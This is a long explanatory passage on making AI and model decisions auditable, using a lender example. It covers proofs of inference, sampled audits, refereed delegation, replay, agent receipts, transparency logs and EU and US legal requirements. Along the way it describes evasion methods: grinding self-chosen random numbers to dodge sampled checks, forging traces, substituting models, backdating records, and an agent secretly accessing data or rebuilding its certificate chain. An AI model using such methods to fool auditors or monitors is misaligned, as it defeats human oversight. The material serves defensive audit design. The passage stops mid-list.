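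Millions of paths were evaluated in attempts to forge traces for Llama-2-7B, and every forgery left a measurable difference. But these attacks changed many neurons at once, so they are little evidence about a provider that carefully changes one.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of arbitrary forgeries remains open for language models. They say their analysis does extend to models with only two possible answers, because a cheat can only flip the answer. This claim seems too strong, since the lender in the example only flipped the answer and still escaped detection half the time.

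However, the method is much faster than zkLLM, which proves every step of a run. On a single consumer graphics card, committing to a Llama-2-7B trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the opened path took 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run on the same machine. But the opened path is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM's proof, and it reveals some of the weights.

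### Choosing the sample after the commitment

A provider can also sample larger parts of a run and prove each one cryptographically. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a run into chunks of layers, commit to the numbers that pass between the chunks, and only then sample which chunks to prove. They always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

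For Llama-2-70B, they proved those two chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161. Proving took 1,259 seconds. Checking the proofs took 46.3 seconds and did not require the weights. If exactly one of the 161 chunks is false, the random sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent audits to find the same fault with 95% probability.

Proving several requests together also saves time, because the proving time depends far more on the size of the model than on the length of the text. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving twelve requests together took 181.9 seconds, 6.5 times faster than proving them separately would have been. But the twelve requests share one random sample, so they count as a single audit.

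The provider must not be able to predict or influence the sample. In the proofs of the previous section, the prover computed its own "random" numbers by hashing what it had already sent. This is safe when a false claim passes with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, since the prover could never try often enough to get one through. But when a sample has a realistic chance of missing false chunks, the provider could invent some numbers, hash them to see which chunks it would have to prove, and start again until the sample missed the false ones.

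Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. At that speed, a provider would need about 100 attempts, or 1.25 seconds, to evade a sample that had a 99% chance of catching it. The random numbers must therefore come from someone else, after the provider has registered a single commitment for that request. If the provider could register a thousand commitments and choose one after seeing the random numbers, it could evade the sample in the same way.

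The same order matters in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), where the record is much smaller. For each token, the provider commits to the 32 strongest features that a second network detects in one layer of the model, and the verifier then chooses which tokens to inspect.

### Two servers and a referee

In refereed delegation, a client pays two companies to run the same model. If their answers differ, a referee can find out which company is wrong without running the model, as long as one of them is honest. The client therefore doesn't have to rely on a random sample happening to include the error. Some blockchain systems, including Arbitrum, already use this method for ordinary programs. They accept a result by default and search for an error only if somebody challenges it.

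In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, both servers list the activations in the same order, with each neuron after the neurons that feed it. Each server commits to a list in which every entry contains one activation and a hash of all the activations before it. If the two servers have the same entry at some position, they must also agree on every earlier activation, because otherwise the hashes would differ.

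Suppose the servers agree on entry 0, which is part of the input, and disagree on entry 16, which is the answer. The referee looks for the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range:

- At entry 8 they agree, so the first disagreement is between 9 and 16.
- At entry 12 they disagree, so it is between 9 and 12.
- At entry 10 they agree, so it is 11 or 12.
- At entry 11 they disagree, so it is 11.

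The servers then open the weights and activations that feed neuron 11. They agree on those activations, so the referee computes this one neuron and sees which server has the right value.

Each doubling of the list adds only one round. Anchuri and colleagues committed to about 50 million numbers in their Llama-2-7B speed test, and a referee could search that many in 26 rounds. They prove that the referee always accepts the correct answer if at least one server is honest. A false value for a single neuron is no harder to find than false values for thousands, and the proof makes no assumptions about how traces differ between models.

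However, the client pays for every answer twice, and two servers that collude can agree on a false answer. Both servers also see the client's query and need the weights, which a lender may not want to give to another company. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for open-weight models that is private as well as verifiable. It lets a client use Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage instead of the 140 GB needed to run the model locally.

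Refereed delegation also assumes that honest servers compute exactly the same numbers. Two honest servers with different graphics cards may compute values for an early neuron that differ in the last digit, and the referee would then blame one of them for a rounding difference.

### CommitLLM

An auditor can limit this problem by tolerating rounding differences only where they are unavoidable. *CommitLLM*, from LambdaClass and researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, takes this approach for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

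The provider runs the model on its usual graphics cards and returns a receipt with each reply. The receipt commits the provider to the trace, the prompt, the settings, the random numbers used to choose words, and the length of the reply. If someone challenges the reply, the provider opens the trace at the tokens and layers the auditor requests.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying activations by large tables of weights. The models that LambdaClass tested use 8-bit whole numbers for this, so the validator can check the results exactly. The check uses a random combination like the one in the previous section, where the validator's random number was 10 and the test was 13 × 5 − 42 × 3 = −61. CommitLLM's validator chooses its random numbers before any audit and computes the equivalents of 13 and −42 in advance from the public weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it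 then needs 8,192 multiplications to check a result, compared with nearly 17 million to recompute it.

The validator must keep its random numbers secret. A provider that knew about the 10 could report the two sums as 19 and −8 instead of 9 and −7, because 9 + 10 × (−7) and 19 + 10 × (−8) both equal −61. Anyone who doesn't trust the validator can download the weights and choose new random numbers.

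Attention still uses floating-point arithmetic, so the validator allows small differences when it recomputes it. In tests of two models on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, over 99.8% of the values were within one step of the recomputed value on the 8-bit scale, and the largest difference was 9 steps. Tampering that stayed within the permitted differences would pass. Routine audits check only a sample of the results the model stored for earlier tokens, but an auditor can ask for all of them.

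Recording the run slows generation by 12–14%. This figure excludes the overhead of building the final commitment, which LambdaClass describes as larger and measures separately. Checking one token from Llama 70B takes about 1.3 milliseconds for a routine audit of ten layers and about 10 milliseconds for a full audit. The system is still a prototype, and its Lean proofs are unfinished.

### Replay and rounding

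An auditor with access to the weights can run the model again and compare the results. The provider has to keep only the input, the settings, the random seed and the output, plus one copy of the weights for each version of the model. According to *DiFR*, if the software is deterministic and the model, software and device stay the same, the auditor can run the model once and demand an exact match.

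With ordinary software, even the same graphics card can give different results. To add thousands of numbers, a card divides them into groups, adds each group and combines the totals. The grouping can depend on the type of card and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the card processes together. Because the card rounds each intermediate total, a different grouping can change the result, just as the order of operations did in the earlier example with 1 and 100,000,000.

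*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traced this variation on a single card to batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested matrix multiplication with Nvidia's standard library on three types of card. On all three, the result for a request differed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested from its result when processed alone. Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change a reply when two possible next words have almost the same score.

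A provider can prevent this by using software that always groups the numbers the same way. Researchers disagree about how much overhead this adds. *LLM-42* (2026) calls the approach a poor fit for real services, and *CoRun* (2026) found that it could make a single matrix multiplication up to 36.2 times slower.

The newer method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gave the same result at every batch size with much less slowdown. Software that changed the grouping to suit each batch size was only 5–25% faster for batches of up to 16 on two of the GPUs, and 2–9% faster for batches of 32. *CoRun* pads each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text, which keeps the grouping the same without special software. Deterministic inference therefore looks fast enough to be practical for a provider that controls its own hardware, although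 the worst results show that poorly chosen software can make it much slower.

Without deterministic inference, an auditor has to use statistical matching, which means accepting differences within a tolerance fixed beforehand. The auditor should give the model the recorded reply and compare the token it picks at each position with the recorded one, because a newly generated reply could diverge completely after one different word. Suppose the replay disagrees with the record at 1% of positions if the promised model wrote the reply, and at 10% if a cheaper model did. In a 300-token reply, the auditor would expect about 3 disagreements in the first case and 30 in the second, which are easy to tell apart. If the output is just "approve" or "refuse", the auditor has only one position to compare and can learn very little from it.

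Some models are also much harder to replay than others. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested nine models from seven providers and found that they differed by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they repeated outputs. Zhou proposes that each AI agent declare in advance how far a replay may differ from the original run, so that an auditor can flag any replay that exceeds this threshold. A less consistent model needs a looser threshold, so it is harder to detect if another model has been substituted for it.

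Rounding also makes it harder to open old commitments. The trace of one short run in the Llama-2-7B test contains 50 million numbers, which take up about 100 MB at two bytes each. A provider would rather recompute this trace when an auditor asks for it than store it. But if the recomputed trace differs in even one digit, its hash won't match the commitment. The provider must therefore either run the model deterministically or store the original trace.

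### The order-matching case

Some audits can avoid these difficulties by checking only the answer. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, a work in progress, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider an exchange that uses a learned model to match buy and sell orders. They separate the check that an allocation obeys its constraints from the check that the declared model produced it.

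To have the allocation checked, the exchange sends a smart contract the hashes of the market data and the model, the Merkle root of the allocation, and figures for balances and fairness. The contract tests whether the money paid in equals the money paid out plus fees. It also tests whether the fairness figures are within published limits, including a limit on how differently the model may treat groups of traders.

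If everything passes, the contract provisionally accepts the allocation and opens a challenge period, during which anyone can recompute the figures from the stored data. A successful challenger earns a reward and the exchange pays a penalty, while an unsuccessful challenger loses a deposit.

Suppose buyers pay 1,000, sellers receive 998 and the exchange charges a fee of 2. The balances are correct, but they would also be correct if an employee had overridden the model to give a friend the best trade. One trade among thousands would hardly affect the fairness figures either. Somebody has to replay the model's decision to discover the override.

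Cheng and colleagues offer two kinds of replay. In open replay, the exchange publishes its weights and anyone can run the model on the recorded market data. This requires the least trust, but competitors can copy the model, and traders can practise against it to find its weaknesses. In permissioned replay, the exchange encrypts the weights and divides the key among the members of a committee. If someone raises a challenge, members combine enough shares to decrypt the weights, run the model and sign the result. The weights stay out of public view, but if enough members collude, they can leak the model or sign a false result.

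Permissioned replay probably suits the lender better too, because borrowers could use published weights to work out which details to change on an application.

In open replay, any mismatch counts as a valid challenge, so an honest exchange could lose money just because a challenger used a different graphics card. This is easier to solve here than for a large language model. The matching network has only three small layers, so the exchange could feasibly run it in exact integer arithmetic.

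### How many runs to check

If a fraction f of all runs is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of runs are false, 299 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of finding at least one, whether the service has ten thousand runs or ten billion. If only one run in a million is false, 299 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding one.

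Zhou uses this formula in reverse to interpret an audit that finds no false runs. If all 299 checked runs pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are false. A service with ten million runs a year could still have almost 100,000 false ones.

The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false run. If 1% of runs contain one false chunk each and the auditor uses the 70B test by Lim and Yong, a random audit finds a fault with probability 0.01 × 3/161. The auditor would then need about 16,000 audits instead of 299.

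Sampling works best against a provider that profits only by cheating often. Suppose a provider saves one cent per request by using a smaller model, and auditors check one request in a thousand. If the auditors always recognise the smaller model, a fine above $10 per false run caught makes cheating unprofitable on average. The fine deters the provider only if it can pay and expects the auditors to keep checking.

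Sampling is a poor defence when a single false run is very profitable or does serious harm. If an employee changes one of a million loan decisions, a sample of 299 will almost certainly miss it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 950,000 decisions. In such cases each decision needs its own proof, or the person it affects needs the right to demand one. An applicant who suspects that the lender cheated her can then demand a proof for her own loan without waiting for an auditor to pick it.

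### Auditing the loan a year later

Suppose the lender approved the loan and sold it to a bank, and the borrower stopped paying a year later. The bank hires an auditor to find out whether the lender's model really approved her.

The auditor asks the lender for the record of the decision, the random number hashed with it, and the other hashes needed to reach the Merkle root. It also asks for the weights, the software version, the type of processor and any random seed. It gets the root and the commitment to the weights from wherever the lender published them at the time, because a dishonest lender could supply new ones to match a false record. It then makes five checks:

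1. **The record.** The auditor hashes the record and works up the tree to the published root. If the result doesn't match, the lender has supplied the wrong record or the wrong hashes. The auditor should stop until the lender corrects this, because the remaining checks would be about a record that the lender may have written last week.
2. **The input.** The auditor compares the recorded income with the borrower's payslips. If the record shows 3,300 and the payslips show 3,000, somebody entered or supplied a false figure. The model may still have worked correctly on the figure it received.
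3. **The rule.** The auditor checks that 100 × 1,000 is at most 35 × 3,000. If this fails, the loan broke the lender's rule, whichever model approved it.
4. **The weights.** The auditor hashes the weights and compares the result with the commitment that was in force on the day of the decision. A mismatch means that these are not the committed weights. The lender may have kept the wrong file, or it may be hiding the model it used.
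5. **The replay.** The auditor runs the model on the recorded input, with the same software and type of processor, and compares the scores. If the record shows 1.00 and the replay gives −1.00, the committed model doesn't approve this loan. The auditor should repeat the run on a second machine before accusing anyone, in case the first was set up wrongly.

The first three checks take almost no computing and don't need the model. If they reveal a false income or a broken rule, the bank may not need the replay. If all five checks succeed, the committed model gives the recorded answer for the true income. A clerk could still have typed the same answer without running the model, but the bank would have bought the same loan.

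The lender may no longer have the data. The published root can't restore it, because a hash can identify the right record but doesn't contain it. If only the weights are missing, the auditor can still make the first three checks. If the record is missing, the auditor can use the borrower's copy, provided the borrower kept one with its random number and hashes. If nobody has a copy, the auditor can report only that it could not verify the decision.

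A lender with something to hide would prefer that report to a failed audit, so the bank's contract with the lender should state how long the lender must keep its records and count missing data within that period as a failure. Lim and Yong likewise let each service decide what happens when a provider refuses to answer a challenge.

Keeping records for a long time costs little for loan decisions, because each record is small and one copy of the weights is enough for every decision made with that version. It costs much more for a chat service. At 1 KB per token, a provider that generates a billion tokens a day would accumulate about 365 TB a year, so it has a strong reason to insist on a short audit period.

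## When a record of a decision counts as verifiable

A lender can keep every record for as long as its contract requires, and the bank's auditor may still have nothing to check. The four positions differ on what a record must contain because they require it to prove different things.

When a certificate covers only the answer, an auditor can check that the loan obeys the 35% rule using just the income, the repayment, the decision and the rule. If the figures are right, it doesn't matter who recorded them or when. Checking a proof of inference also requires the commitment to the weights. But to check whether applicants from one district fared worse than the rest, the auditor needs all of the lender's decisions, including any the lender would rather leave out.

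Five tests cover these needs. A record can fail one of them and still support a claim that doesn't depend on it.

### An exact claim, tied to its inputs

The auditor can check the lender's record of the loan if the lender writes "The repayment of 1,000 is at most 35% of the recorded monthly income of 3,000." If the lender writes only "Reviewed and found compliant," the auditor can't check it, because the lender hasn't stated what the loan complied with.

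Claims about human review are often vague in the same way. Zexun Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, points out that when a person is said to have approved an AI agent's action, the reviewer may have been able to stop it, another system may have had that power, or the reviewer may only have seen a report afterwards. Wang's certificates therefore have a field that records which of these was the case. If the lender's manager received the file a day after the money went out, "approved by a manager" may be true, but the manager could not have prevented the loan.

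A record can also combine true statements that don't describe the same decision. The lender might have a signed application, a signed list of its model versions and a signed copy of each year's rules. If nothing ties the application to one model version, the lender can wait for a complaint and then name whichever version gives the convenient answer. To prevent this, the lender must hash or sign the input, output, model version, rule and validator version together.

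It is easy to forget to record the validator version. In the workshop example, a validator that didn't check for negative multipliers would have accepted a false bound of 8. If its developers later added the check, a reader couldn't tell from an old record containing only "accepted" which version had accepted the bound.

A careful list of inputs may still be incomplete. Suppose the loan model also looks up the applicant's address in an outside database, and the record doesn't mention this. A replay a year later may give a different score because the database has changed. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) describe a system that hashes together each step's declared versions, settings and inputs. They acknowledge that a validator can't discover an undeclared input from the record alone.

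### A time that the author did not choose

The lender wrote its record in June, after the borrower missed a payment, but dated it 14 March and added a warning that the model never produced. The auditor can't tell, because the lender filled in the date itself.

To pass this test, the lender sends a commitment to an outside party, which timestamps it. If the timestamp is 14 March, the lender can't have written the record in June.

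A timestamp from an outside party also helps when someone steals a signing key. Suppose a thief takes a company's key on 1 June and the company revokes it on 5 June. On 10 June the thief signs a false record and dates it 20 May, before the theft. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes judging a record by when a public log added it. The log added this one on 10 June, after the company revoked the key, so a checker would reject it. A false record that the thief submitted between 1 and 5 June would still pass.

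### A check that outsiders can run

If a lender answers questions about old loans through a web page that shows a green tick, a borrower is still relying on the lender's word, even if the page is accurate. She needs the record, the rule and the validator, so that she or someone she chooses can run the check on another machine.

The validator should also share as little code as possible with the system it checks. Suppose the lender's software misreads a repayment of 1,000 as 1. A validator that reads the file with the same routine will make the same mistake and accept a loan that breaks the rule.

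### No missing entries

Suppose the lender made 1,000 decisions in March but recorded only 900, leaving out 100 refusals. Each record states an exact claim, binds the versions together and carries an outside timestamp, and anyone can run the validator. Every check on the 900 records succeeds, but an auditor looking for unfair refusals may still reach the wrong conclusion.

Completeness is the hardest test for a record to pass, because the auditor needs outside evidence of events that the record doesn't mention.

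### How ActiveEvidence records its choices

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveEvidence*, show how the tests apply to an AI agent that answers questions using images. The agent starts with basic facts about each image, such as its size and format, and each image it looks at uses part of a fixed budget. After each look, it decides whether to fetch another image, answer or abstain.

A learned model scores the options, including how well pairs of images work together. Scoring every pair is slow, so the agent computes an upper limit for each option it hasn't fully scored. It stops when none of these options could beat its current choice by more than a set tolerance. For example, if the current choice scores 0.62, no other option can score above 0.625 and the tolerance is 0.01, the agent can stop. In tests, it computed an average of 19.6 pair scores per decision instead of 191.4, and it made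 the same choice as full scoring 99.2% of the time.

Before it acts, the agent commits to a certificate. The certificate contains hashes of the information the agent had, the options available to it, the ones within its budget, and their scores and costs. It also contains the chosen action, the margin at which the agent stopped scoring, a hash of the scoring model and a hash of the previous certificate.

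A separately written verifier then makes three checks:

- **Consistency.** The committed model would choose this action from the recorded state, within the tolerance.
- **Completeness.** Nothing is missing from the record after an agreed starting point.
- **Receipts.** The recorded requests and costs match those of a monitor that handles every image request.

Hashes that the agent makes itself can support only the consistency check. Suppose the agent secretly looks at image B, then starts its record and fetches images A and C, which its model would have chosen anyway. Every hash is correct and both recorded choices are consistent with the model, so a verifier that has only the agent's files can't detect that the agent looked at B. The monitor's receipts reveal the omission because there are three of them and the record shows only two requests.

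The hashes don't stop the agent from changing an early certificate, because it built the chain and can recompute all the later hashes in moments. To make such a change detectable, an outside store keeps the final hash, which a rewritten chain would not match.

The trusted base therefore includes the monitor, the meter that measures costs and the outside store. If one company runs all of these and the agent, an outsider still has to trust that company's claim that the record is complete.

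Hu and colleagues tested the verifier on 2,000 altered traces, and it detected 96.7% of the alterations. In a separate test, they rebuilt the whole chain after the final hash was stored. The verifier rejected 189 of 200 such traces, wrongly accepted 7 and left 4 undecided. If it had compared each chain with the correct stored hash, it should have rejected all 200. The seven false acceptances therefore look like gaps in the implementation, and they can't count as a normal error rate for a validator that must be sound. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials for each of two kinds of attack on their own system, and their validator rejected every altered trace.

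In *ActiveEvidence*, 98.5% of replays exactly matched the original record, but only 97.2% had the same actions. This discrepancy also needs explaining, because identical records contain identical actions, so the share with the same actions shouldn't be lower.

The consistency check also depends entirely on the agent's own scoring model. If the model overrates blurred photographs, a valid certificate can show that fetching one was the right choice by the model's scores. Hu and colleagues check whether the images helped by comparing the agent's choices with labels that people or programs prepared separately.

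### Freezing the record before the outcome is known

The labels record whether a question needed an image and which images were useful. Hu and colleagues add them only after committing to the hash of the finished trace, a step they call freezing. They prove that this keeps the labels out of the trace, provided the agent's choices depended only on the information it was allowed to see, its budget and declared random numbers.

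The committed trace is conditionally independent of the labels, given what the agent was allowed to see. Someone who already knows all of that information cannot predict the trace any better by also learning the labels. The proof goes through the trace one event at a time. The agent produces the first event without using the labels, and it produces each later event using only earlier events and permitted information.

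The same method would make the lender's records more useful to a regulator. Suppose that in March the model predicts a 4% risk that the borrower will default, and she defaults a year later. A lender that wrote its record after the default could claim that the model had predicted 40%. If the lender committed to the prediction in March, it can't change the figure later, and the regulator can use a year of such records to measure the model's accuracy.

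As in a sampled audit, the lender must make only one commitment for each decision, or it could later choose between 4% and 40%.

Freezing doesn't prove that the agent never saw the labels. If a hospital names an image file "tumour_017", the agent can learn the answer before the freeze, and the commitment will preserve a trace that depends on that answer. Hu and colleagues looked for leaks through file details, stored data, error messages and response times. They also deliberately tried to read the labels early 200 times, and the system rejected 198 of those attempts.

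### Who signs the record

In the simplest arrangement, the system signs its own record. The signature shows that nobody without the key changed the record afterwards, but it gives little protection against the system itself. Figuera objects that if an attacker takes control of an agent, the code that misbehaves also writes the log.

A monitor provides better evidence than the agent's own record, because it logs the agent's requests whether or not the agent reports them. That evidence is weaker if the lender's own staff run both the agent and the monitor, because an employee with access to both can make the two records agree.

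In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the receiver of each action signs instead. Suppose the lender rents its agent from a software company, and the agent tells a bank to pay out a loan. The bank signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains hashes of the instruction and the result, and records whether the bank carried out the instruction. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the lender can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The lender can then check what the agent did without trusting the software company.

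The bank needs to know whose key to encrypt with, and a hijacked agent might supply the attacker's. Sello therefore puts the lender's public key in the token that authorises the agent. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.

In Figuera's laptop tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to send the receipt to a real log. Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and marks all seven as lacking a signature by the receiver. But the paper also says that one of them, Signet, has the receiving server sign its responses, so Sello's novelty lies more in combining such signatures with encryption and a public log.

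A receiver can sign only what it saw, so the bank's receipt shows that the agent ordered a payment of 20,000 but not the model's score or the applicant's income. Banks and other services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera says none had adopted Sello in 2026.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent institutions sign the facts on which an action depends. The agent first declares what it intends to do. A central hub returns a new random identifier and a list of required facts, and the agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an institution that can vouch for it. Each signature covers the fact, the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and refuses the action unless the rule permits it.

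In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, separate bodies confirm the patient's record, the absence of a dangerous drug interaction and the licence to prescribe. For the loan, the applicant's employer could confirm that she earns 3,000 a month. The statement would include the loan's identifier, so the lender couldn't reuse it for another application. The employer also couldn't have signed it before the lender declared the loan, because the identifier didn't exist until then.

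This would help with a false income in the lender's record, which the audit a year later could discover only from payslips. However, Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub verifies who signed a statement, not whether it is true. If her employer exaggerates her income as a favour, the signature is still valid. She could also lose her job before the statement expires.

These signatures cover different facts, so a lender could combine them. The employer would sign the income, an enclave or a proof of inference would cover the score, and the bank would sign the payment.

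### Transparency logs

Whoever signs a record, someone has to keep it where nobody can quietly change it. A transparency log does this with a public Merkle tree. Suppose a log holds four loan decisions whose hashes are A, B, C and D. If H is the hash function, the log's operator computes:

AB = H(A, B)

CD = H(C, D)

root = H(AB, CD)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. The borrower with the third decision hashes her record to get C. The operator gives her D and AB. She hashes C with D to get CD, then hashes AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the published root, her record is in the log.

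A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(AB, C), when the log had three entries. After the operator adds the fourth entry, it gives the auditor AB, C and D. The auditor checks that H(AB, C) equals the saved root and that H(AB, H(C, D)) equals the new one. If the operator had replaced the second decision, AB would have changed, and the operator could not find values that passed both checks.

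An operator might still show one tree to the auditor and another to the borrower. To make this harder, independent witnesses sign each root after checking it against the roots they signed before.

Neither kind of proof would reveal a fifth decision that the lender never submitted, because the four entries would still produce a valid root and no earlier entry would have been changed or removed.

### Finding the missing decisions

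A search can omit decisions that are in the log. Figuera points out that an operator could return ten matching receipts when the log contains twenty, and all ten would pass every check. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services submit each receipt to several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that its search results are complete, which would at least make it answerable for an omission. These measures don't help with events that nobody submitted.

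Rhodes and Kang give conditions under which every action must leave a record. In their design, only one component holds the credentials needed to make a lasting change. Before it makes one, it must report the change to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If no other credentials work and nobody has compromised the recorder's key, every change is recorded before it happens.

A lender could apply this to payments by giving its payment program the only password to the loan account. If an employee has a second password, the guarantee fails. Rhodes and Kang therefore calculate their security bound by adding the chance of an unrecorded action to the chances of an undeclared input, a faulty clock and a broken signature or hash. If an action has a 1% chance of going unrecorded, better cryptography can't bring the bound below 1%. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company that built the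 system, measured its overhead at about 2.7 milliseconds on a single machine, but they didn't measure how often actions go unrecorded in practice.

Refusals are harder to count than approvals. An auditor can compare approved loans with the money that left the lender's account, but a refused application moves no money. The lender can address this by giving each applicant a signed, numbered receipt when she applies. If she later can't find a decision with her number in the log, she can prove that an entry is missing. This works only if applicants keep their receipts and some of them check the log.

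### An unalterable record of a false prediction

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, tries to protect a company's payments from its own managers. A model estimates how likely each payment request is to be fraudulent. A smart contract on a blockchain records the score and the five inputs that contributed most to it, and it releases the money only after the required managers approve. On the Polygon blockchain, the process usually costs less than one cent per payment.

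Wang simulates a finance manager who approves five payments, totalling $50,000, to a supplier he secretly controls. The model gives each payment a fraud probability above 0.85. The manager could delete these warnings from an ordinary system before the auditors arrived, but he can't delete them from the blockchain, so the auditors see the scores next to his approvals.

But the model runs on an ordinary server, because blockchains are too limited to run it. If the manager also controls that server, he can submit a score of 0.05 for each payment. The blockchain will then preserve five false scores, which may look more trustworthy to an auditor because nobody can alter them. Wang acknowledges that the recorded score may not have been honestly computed.

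One suggested remedy is to register a hash of the model and have the server include it in every signed response. This is weak against someone who controls the server, because they can run a different model and copy the registered hash into the response. Wang's stronger suggestions are to run the model in an enclave, or to have several independent servers compute the score and accept it only when enough of them agree.

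If one company controls all the computers that maintain a blockchain, the company's administrators can rewrite the record. Wang advises companies against relying on such a private chain to prevent fraud and recommends one that outside auditors help to run.

### What law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

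The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a similar six-month minimum in Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

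These logging duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Articles 12 and 19 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 12 requires much less than the five tests do. It doesn't require commitments, outside timestamps or a validator that others can run, and a lender could keep the logs in a database that its own staff can edit. The six-month minimum would be too short for the bank in the earlier example, whose borrower stopped paying after a year, although the lender's purpose or financial law may require a longer period. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't show how people and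 AI systems shared the work, or whether human oversight took place.

In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process produces accurate results. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication (whether a record is what someone claims it is) with reliability.

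Proposed Rule 707 would focus on reliability. Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* explains that a party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and that the system applied reliable methods reliably to the facts. Courts already apply this standard to expert witnesses. But the responsible committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

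Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would leave much of the record untested. A lender could show that its method was reliable without showing that it wrote this record in March or kept the records of all its refusals.

The closest technical work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Its SCITT working group is standardising signed statements and transparency logs for supply chains. As of May 2026, Figuera found no draft from the group that covered the actions of AI agents, though individuals had submitted drafts that did. One defines signed receipts for access decisions but doesn't require a transparency log. Another is meant for such logs, but the company that operates the agent also runs the gateway that signs the receipts. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and neither of these is yet a standard.

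### How much is enough

Most of the tests take little computing to pass. Writing an exact claim and hashing the versions together takes almost none, and the systems built by Figuera and by Rhodes and Kang sign their records in milliseconds. A lender has little excuse for omitting these steps when someone may later question its decisions. The serious disagreement is over completeness, which requires outside parties or strict control of every route by which the system can act.

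A regulator investigating discrimination needs a complete record of a lender's loan decisions, but an applicant checking only her own loan doesn't. Demanding completeness for every certificate would therefore be wasteful, but a lender shouldn't present a collection of valid certificates as a full account of its decisions.

A blind trial could show how much each part of a record contributes. One team would prepare several versions of the same loan records, from plain logs to receipts signed by outsiders. It would then alter scores, substitute models, falsify dates and remove refusals. Auditors who didn't know about these changes would try to find them, and the organisers would compare their success with the cost of each version. The attack tests on ActiveEvidence and Proof of Execution are weaker evidence, because the developers designed both the attacks and the validators.

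Completeness also needs to be measured in real use. For a year, a lender could give every applicant a numbered receipt, and an outside body could then count how many receipt numbers had no decision in the log. That count could be used to estimate the failure rate that Rhodes and Kang include in their bound but do not measure.

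## How constraints and boundaries are fixed in advance

A lender that writes the rule after making its decisions can get any certificate it wants, even if the log has a decision for every receipt number. For example, it can lend to someone whose repayment is 40% of her income, announce a 40% cap the next day, and attach a valid certificate that the loan obeys the cap.

A committed boundary is a threshold, tolerance or constraint that someone fixes with a commitment before the decisions it will be used to judge. Few people would defend setting it afterwards, but many published schemes don't state when each part becomes fixed, and people disagree about who should fix the boundary.

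### Four things to commit

A lender could choose the model too late, as well as the constraint. It could refuse an applicant first, then train a new model that returns "refuse" for her, commit to that model and prove that it gave that output. The proof of inference would be valid, but she would learn nothing from it because the lender picked the model for its answer.

The numerical tolerance for an auditor's replay needs to be fixed in advance. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who score above zero. The record shows a score of 0.03 and the replay gives −0.02, so the decision changes from approval to denial. This counts as a mismatch if the tolerance is 0.001, but passes as rounding if it is 0.1. A lender that can set the tolerance after the replay has an incentive to choose 0.1.

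Test data is the easiest to abuse. If the model is wrong on 400 of the lender's 5,000 old applications, its error rate is 8%. A lender that selects its test cases after seeing these results can choose 1,000 of the 4,600 applications the model got right and certify an error rate of 0%.

The test data also needs a different order from the rest. A lender that sees the cases before it commits to a model can fit the model to them, so the auditor must reveal them afterwards. The auditor should still fix the pass mark, the number of cases and the method of drawing them in advance, or it could keep drawing until the lender failed. A safe order is:

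1. The rule-setter fixes the constraint, the tolerance, the pass mark and the method of drawing test cases.
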